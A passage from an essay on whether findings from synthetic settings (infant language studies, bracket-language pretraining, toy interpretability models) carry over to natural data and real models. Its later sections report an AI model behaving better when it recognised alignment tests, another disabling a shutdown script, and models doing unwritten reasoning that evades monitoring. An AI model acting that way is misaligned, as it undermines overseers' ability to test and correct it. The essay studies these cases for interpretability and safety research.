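Turnbull and Lany were less successful in a later replication, *Can British-English Learning Infants Segment Words from Italian?*, which used a preregistered analysis and tested 26 infants from Britain. They used an eye-tracker to measure how long the infants looked at a single screen, whereas the original experimenters had watched for head turns towards lights on either side. The infants looked for 10.48 seconds during the high-probability words and 9.80 seconds during the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

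The poster gives an effect size of 0.55 for the original and 0.24 for the replication, but these seem to come from different formulas. Dividing each study's t-value by the square root of its sample size gives 0.70 and 0.24, so an effect as large as the original's would probably have shown up in the replication. But the replication's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 1.8 seconds, which includes the original difference of 1.04 seconds. The replication weakens the evidence for carry-over without contradicting it, and the new method or the infants' dialect could also explain its result.

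### A regularity nobody meant to include

All the words in Saffran and colleagues' language had three syllables. Natural languages have no such regularity, so Johnson and Tyler tested whether infants depended on it. They studied 96 Dutch infants, half aged five and a half months and half eight months. In each age group, 24 infants heard a language of four two-syllable words, and the other 24 heard a language of two two-syllable words and two three-syllable words. The transitional probabilities were equally informative in both languages, at 1.0 inside words and between 0.2 and 0.5 across word boundaries. Every infant heard a different set of invented words, in case some syllables sounded more like Dutch than others.

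When the words were the same length, both age groups listened longer to part-words than to words. The younger infants averaged 8.38 seconds for part-words and 7.44 for words, and the older ones averaged 7.64 and 6.56. When the lengths varied, the differences almost vanished (7.03 and 7.14 seconds for the younger infants, 8.31 and 8.13 for the older ones). A significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other, but Johnson and Tyler compared the two languages directly and found that these results did, with a p-value of about 0.004.

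The mixed language also had ten different syllables instead of eight and lasted 50 seconds longer. Johnson and Tyler consider these differences unimportant, since infants in other studies had learned languages with 12 syllables from three minutes of speech. A pilot study with equal numbers of syllables had given the same pattern. The durations and word counts imply that the tested words also made up a third of the uniform stream but only a quarter of the mixed one. This difference seems too small to explain a complete failure, but a stricter design would have matched the proportions.

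Natural Italian has words of many lengths, yet the infants in Pelucchi and colleagues' study succeeded. Other features of natural speech may make up for the lack of a uniform word length. Johnson and Tyler cite a 2005 study by Thiessen, Hill and Saffran in which infants learned a mixed-length language when the voice had the exaggerated melody adults use with babies, but not when it had the melody they use with each other. Familiar words may help too. Mersad and Nazzi followed up the infants' failure in Johnson and Tyler's study in *When Mommy Comes to the Rescue of Statistics* (2012), and concluded that infants combine statistics with what they already know.

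The table gives the average listening or looking times of the eight-month-olds, in seconds.

| Study | Speech | High-probability words | Part-words or low-probability words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffran and colleagues, second experiment | Artificial, equal lengths | 6.77 | 7.60 |
| Johnson and Tyler | Artificial, equal lengths | 6.56 | 7.64 |
| Johnson and Tyler | Artificial, mixed lengths | 8.13 | 8.31 |
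| Pelucchi and colleagues | Natural Italian | 8.75 | 7.71 |
| Turnbull and Lany | Natural Italian | 10.48 | 9.80 |

Infants listened longer to the less familiar strings in the artificial languages, but to the high-probability words in natural Italian speech. Psychologists often explain such reversals by saying that infants prefer familiarity while they are still learning something and novelty once they have learned it well. That is plausible, but it lets a researcher count a difference in either direction as a success. The finding that infants distinguish the two kinds of string carried over to natural speech, but the more specific prediction that they listen longer to the unfamiliar kind did not.

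### Do laboratory scores predict language learning?

An effect in a group of infants doesn't show that the infants who do best in the laboratory will learn their own language fastest. To find out, researchers have to test children and follow them as they learn to talk. *Advancing Our Understanding of the Link between Statistical Learning and Language Acquisition*, a review, calls for such longitudinal data.

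Unreliable measurements make such predictions difficult. If a test has a reliability of r, its correlation with a perfectly measured outcome can be at most about √r. Turnbull and Lany calculated how consistently infants in the original Italian study behaved on trials of the same type. The reliability was 0.43 for high-probability words and 0.14 for low-probability words, which would limit the correlation to about 0.66 and 0.37, respectively. These estimates are uncertain, and the score of interest is the difference between the times for the two kinds of words, which is usually less reliable than either time alone.

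The eye-tracker gave much more consistent looking times, with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.79, but did not detect a preference. The times may be reliable just because some infants look at screens longer than others, regardless of what they learned. However, infants who watched more during the Italian speech looked longer during high-probability words at the test (r = 0.47) but not during the other words (r = 0.06). Turnbull and Lany take this as some evidence that attention led to learning, but call the analysis exploratory.

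There is better evidence that the same patterns are hard in the laboratory and in natural languages. Lin (2023), in *Are Human Learners Capable of Learning Arbitrary Language Structures*, studied nasal harmony, in which one nasal sound makes the following sounds nasal until a consonant blocks the spread. In natural languages, a consonant such as *t* is more likely to block nasality than *w* is. One group of 31 Taiwanese students learned invented words that followed this tendency, and another group of 29 learned words that reversed it. Two control groups heard words with no nasal harmony.

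The students learned the natural pattern but did not learn the reversed one in the same way or to the same degree. Lin chose speakers of Taiwan Southern Min because nasal harmony is not a productive rule in that language, so their native grammar probably doesn't explain the difference. The result supports using artificial grammars to study what people find easy to learn, but it can't predict how quickly any one person will learn a real language.

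### Brackets before English

Researchers can test whether the structure a network learns from a synthetic language helps it learn a natural one. They train the network on the synthetic language, freeze most of its weights, and see how well it learns the natural language with the rest. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, describe an early example from 2020. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained recurrent networks on music, Java code or nested brackets, then adapted only the input and output embeddings to Spanish. These networks predicted Spanish better than ones that started with random weights.

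Budnikov and Yamshchikov compared three bracket languages, each with 250 types of bracket:

- In the nested language, brackets close in reverse order, as in "( [ ] )".
- In the flat language, they can close in any order, as in "( [ ) ]".
- The flat-shuffle language adds another pattern. It divides the text into blocks of 16 symbols and uses only eight bracket types in each block. Each symbol in a block occurs once, so a network that remembers the earlier ones can predict the last with certainty.

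They trained small transformers with 8 million parameters on these languages, then on simple English stories. For the English training, they retrained either the embeddings alone or the embeddings, the normalisation settings and the last layer. They measured the English loss in nats and gave the models 120 fill-in-the-blank questions, such as whether someone ate breakfast "before" or "after" she went to school. The score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

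| First language | Loss, embeddings only | Loss, last layer too | Questions, embeddings only | Questions, last layer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Flat | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Flat-shuffle | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The flat-shuffle language clearly led to lower English loss. With the last layer retrained, its loss was 2.0, a perplexity of about 7, compared with 11 for the other two languages. The questions give much weaker support, although Budnikov and Yamshchikov say they prove the flat-shuffle language's superiority. With the last layer retrained, it leads the flat language by only 0.01 and beats it on just five of the 12 groups of questions. Each group has only ten questions, and without the group about time, the flat language would lead by 0.23 to 0.22. When only the embeddings change, the flat-shuffle language comes last of the three.

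A model of the same size trained only on English, with all of its weights free to change, did far better (a loss of 1.2 and a score of 0.44). The results don't include a random network with weights frozen in the same places, so we can't tell whether the brackets helped at all. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's experiment did use a random start as its baseline. There is therefore better evidence that synthetic training can help with natural language than there is for this ranking of synthetic languages.

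The reason for the benefit is also uncertain. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Budnikov and Yamshchikov, trained models on random strings with tasks such as copying sentences in the right order. These models later wrote better summaries than models that started from random weights, even though the training text had no grammar. A network trained on brackets might likewise have learned only to copy and look back, rather than anything specific to nesting. A researcher could test this by finding the attention heads that match brackets and switching them off after the English training. If the network then made many more mistakes in sentences with nested clauses but few more in others, what it learned about nesting probably carried over.

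The networks also adapted more easily from flat-shuffle to the flat language than the reverse. With only new embeddings, a network trained on flat-shuffle predicted the flat language as well as one trained on it from scratch (3.8 nats each). A network trained on the flat language and given new embeddings reached 2.5 nats on flat-shuffle, worse than the 2.0 from training from scratch. Findings may likewise carry over from a rich world to a poorer one that shares its patterns, but not the other way, which is a reason to include some worlds that are richer than the tool needs.

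### From toy models to trained networks

The belief-state research described earlier is one of the better cases of a finding carrying over, since representations first seen in small transformers also appeared in ordinary language models. But those models were given synthetic sequences, so the result is not evidence that the finding carries over to natural text.

Work on interference weights has moved towards natural text in smaller steps. When features overlap, a connection meant for one feature also affects others. In the earlier example of three directions 120° apart, a connection with a strength of 1 to the first feature necessarily has a strength of −0.5 to each of the other two. Someone reading the weights might mistake these side effects for part of the network's algorithm.

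Anthropic researchers first studied interference in a toy model that they had trained to implement a known circuit. A weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they could only observe that many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested that these connections were interference but gave no further evidence.

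Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied an intermediate case by training a one-layer transformer. They score each weight by how much it changes the model's outputs and by whether it helps or harms performance. This setting is more natural than the toy model, but nobody chose the circuit in advance, so there is no known circuit to check the results against. In the toy model, a weight's effect on the loss was a good guide to whether it belonged to the circuit. The transformer study can't independently confirm this finding because it defines interference partly by performance.

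The case for superposition is itself disputed. Some neurons in the image network InceptionV1 seemed to respond to unrelated things, and many researchers took this as evidence of superposition. One neuron, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and he blames problems in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He reports that with later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

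He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Neurons that are easy to describe do not rule out superposition, and Heap and colleagues' work on random networks is a reason not to rely on ease of description. But if he is right about networks more generally, synthetic activations with thousands of overlapping features may test SAEs on a problem that natural networks have to a much smaller degree. A toy model can prove that superposition is possible and show when it would be useful, but finding out how common it is requires evidence from natural networks.

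### A ladder of worlds

When a study goes directly from a small grammar to natural text, so many things change at once that a failure is hard to explain. A designer can instead keep the same rule across a series of worlds and change one other property at a time.

Suppose each sentence begins with one of two invented words, *dak* or *vip*, chosen at random. The word after the final full stop is *lom* if the sentence began with *dak* and *sen* if it began with *vip*. A control version pairs the openings and endings at random. After the full stop, a perfect predictor has no uncertainty about the ending in the main version and exactly one bit in the control. This holds whether the words in between come from a tiny grammar or a novel, so the designer knows the exact ground truth for the rule even when nobody knows the probabilities of the other words.

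| World | What changes from the world before |
|---|---|
| Small grammar with equally common words of one token each | (starting point) |
| Same grammar with a few common words and many rare ones | Word frequency |
| Same grammar with words of one to three tokens | Word length |
| Large grammar derived from books | Vocabulary and sentence structure |
| Text of the books themselves | Meaning, topics and everything else the grammar lost |
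| Same text, used to fine-tune a model already trained on English | The network's prior knowledge |

The later steps are larger, and the designer can split them if a result changes. At every step, it is worth checking that the network carries the opening word to the end of the sentence. Replacing the activations that hold *dak* with those that hold *vip* should change the predicted ending from *lom* to *sen*. If it doesn't, a tool that finds no trace of *dak* in those activations may be correct.

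The designer should record predictions before training the networks. For a comparison of SAEs, the designer might predict an effect (rarer openings lead to a lower F1 for the direction that tracks them), a ranking (Matryoshka beats BatchTopK at every step) and a number (an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9). The designer should also state what result would count as failure for each prediction. Otherwise the designer can too easily count opposite results as support, as the infant researchers could have done by accepting a preference in either direction.

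It is worth continuing to test after a failure partway between synthetic and natural data, because a property that natural data adds later can make up for one that an earlier step took away. If researchers had tested infants on words of equal length, then on words of mixed length, and stopped when the infants failed, they would have predicted failure on natural Italian, where Pelucchi and colleagues found success. It is therefore also useful to start with natural data and remove one property, such as the melody of the Italian speech. Testing every combination of five changes would take up to 32 worlds instead of six, so a designer who can't test that many should at least test combinations of the changes most likely to interact.

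Designers should also train several networks with different seeds at each step, and publish the failures as well as the successes. If a tool works in the first three worlds but fails in the fourth, leaving out the failure would give its developers false confidence and deprive them of a specific problem to investigate.

### Testing tools on real tasks instead

Some researchers would spend much less effort on artificial settings. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now choose a safety problem and measure progress with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the larger goal. They exclude toy models, very small language models and models with planted behaviours from the settings they consider broadly useful,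 because they think these are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying oddities that will not generalise.

An important part of the argument comes from their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few active directions, but better scores taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more by testing a practical prediction that probes built on SAE directions would generalise better to new kinds of data. This prediction was mostly false. They still regard SAEs as powerful for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

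The clearest success Nanda and colleagues describe came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simpler method. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied, so they needed no interpretability tool.

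*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also calls for work on problems that matter, "rather than choosing only toy problems". Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

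These are strong reasons to use real tasks when deciding which tools to deploy. A tool that succeeds only on compiled transformers is of little use to someone investigating a cyberattack, and a ranking from the target model is more useful than one from a distant substitute. But real tasks often lack a known answer. Anthropic's 8% figure is more informative than 0%, but nobody knows how often the model would misbehave if it were certain it wasn't being tested. Researchers could test how accurately the subtraction method recovers such a rate by applying it to a model with a planted response to a chosen test cue, since the designer would know the true rate.

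Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that notices only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports their approach, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely the proxy is to drift from the real goal. Synthetic worlds carry the same risk, but their designer can change a suspected shortcut and leave everything else the same.

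The two sides disagree less than the list of excluded settings suggests. Nanda and colleagues accept that toy models and planted behaviours can support great projects, but they want a more convincing link to a real goal. They cite Marks and colleagues' auditing game, which depends on a planted aim, as an example of a good proxy task. They object more to artificial settings with no clear purpose than to settings with known answers.

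If Lindsey is right about unwritten reasoning, known answers may become even more valuable. In the Gemini case, researchers could read the model's reasoning and test their guess by changing the prompt. If models write down less of what they compute, researchers will depend more on tools that read activations and will have fewer ways to check them. To evaluate a monitor for unwritten thoughts, researchers need some cases where they already know what the model left out. Neuroscience shows the risk of working without such cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how different research groups have reached different results from the same brain data and the same question.

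Some tests combine a real model with a known answer. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes several in response to Goodfire's claim that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Goodfire's evidence included the finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. The post argues that such results depend heavily on which texts the researchers used, and that a theory should also predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. It suggests trying interpretability tools on random processes that the model has to learn from its prompt, on nonsense, on unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, and on attempts to get around safety training.

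Only the random process has a complete answer key, since the designer can calculate the right prediction after every symbol. The other texts are closer to situations where a developer might need the tool. For all of them, a simple baseline is to predict the model's behaviour from the prompt alone, then check whether the tool's explanation gives better predictions.
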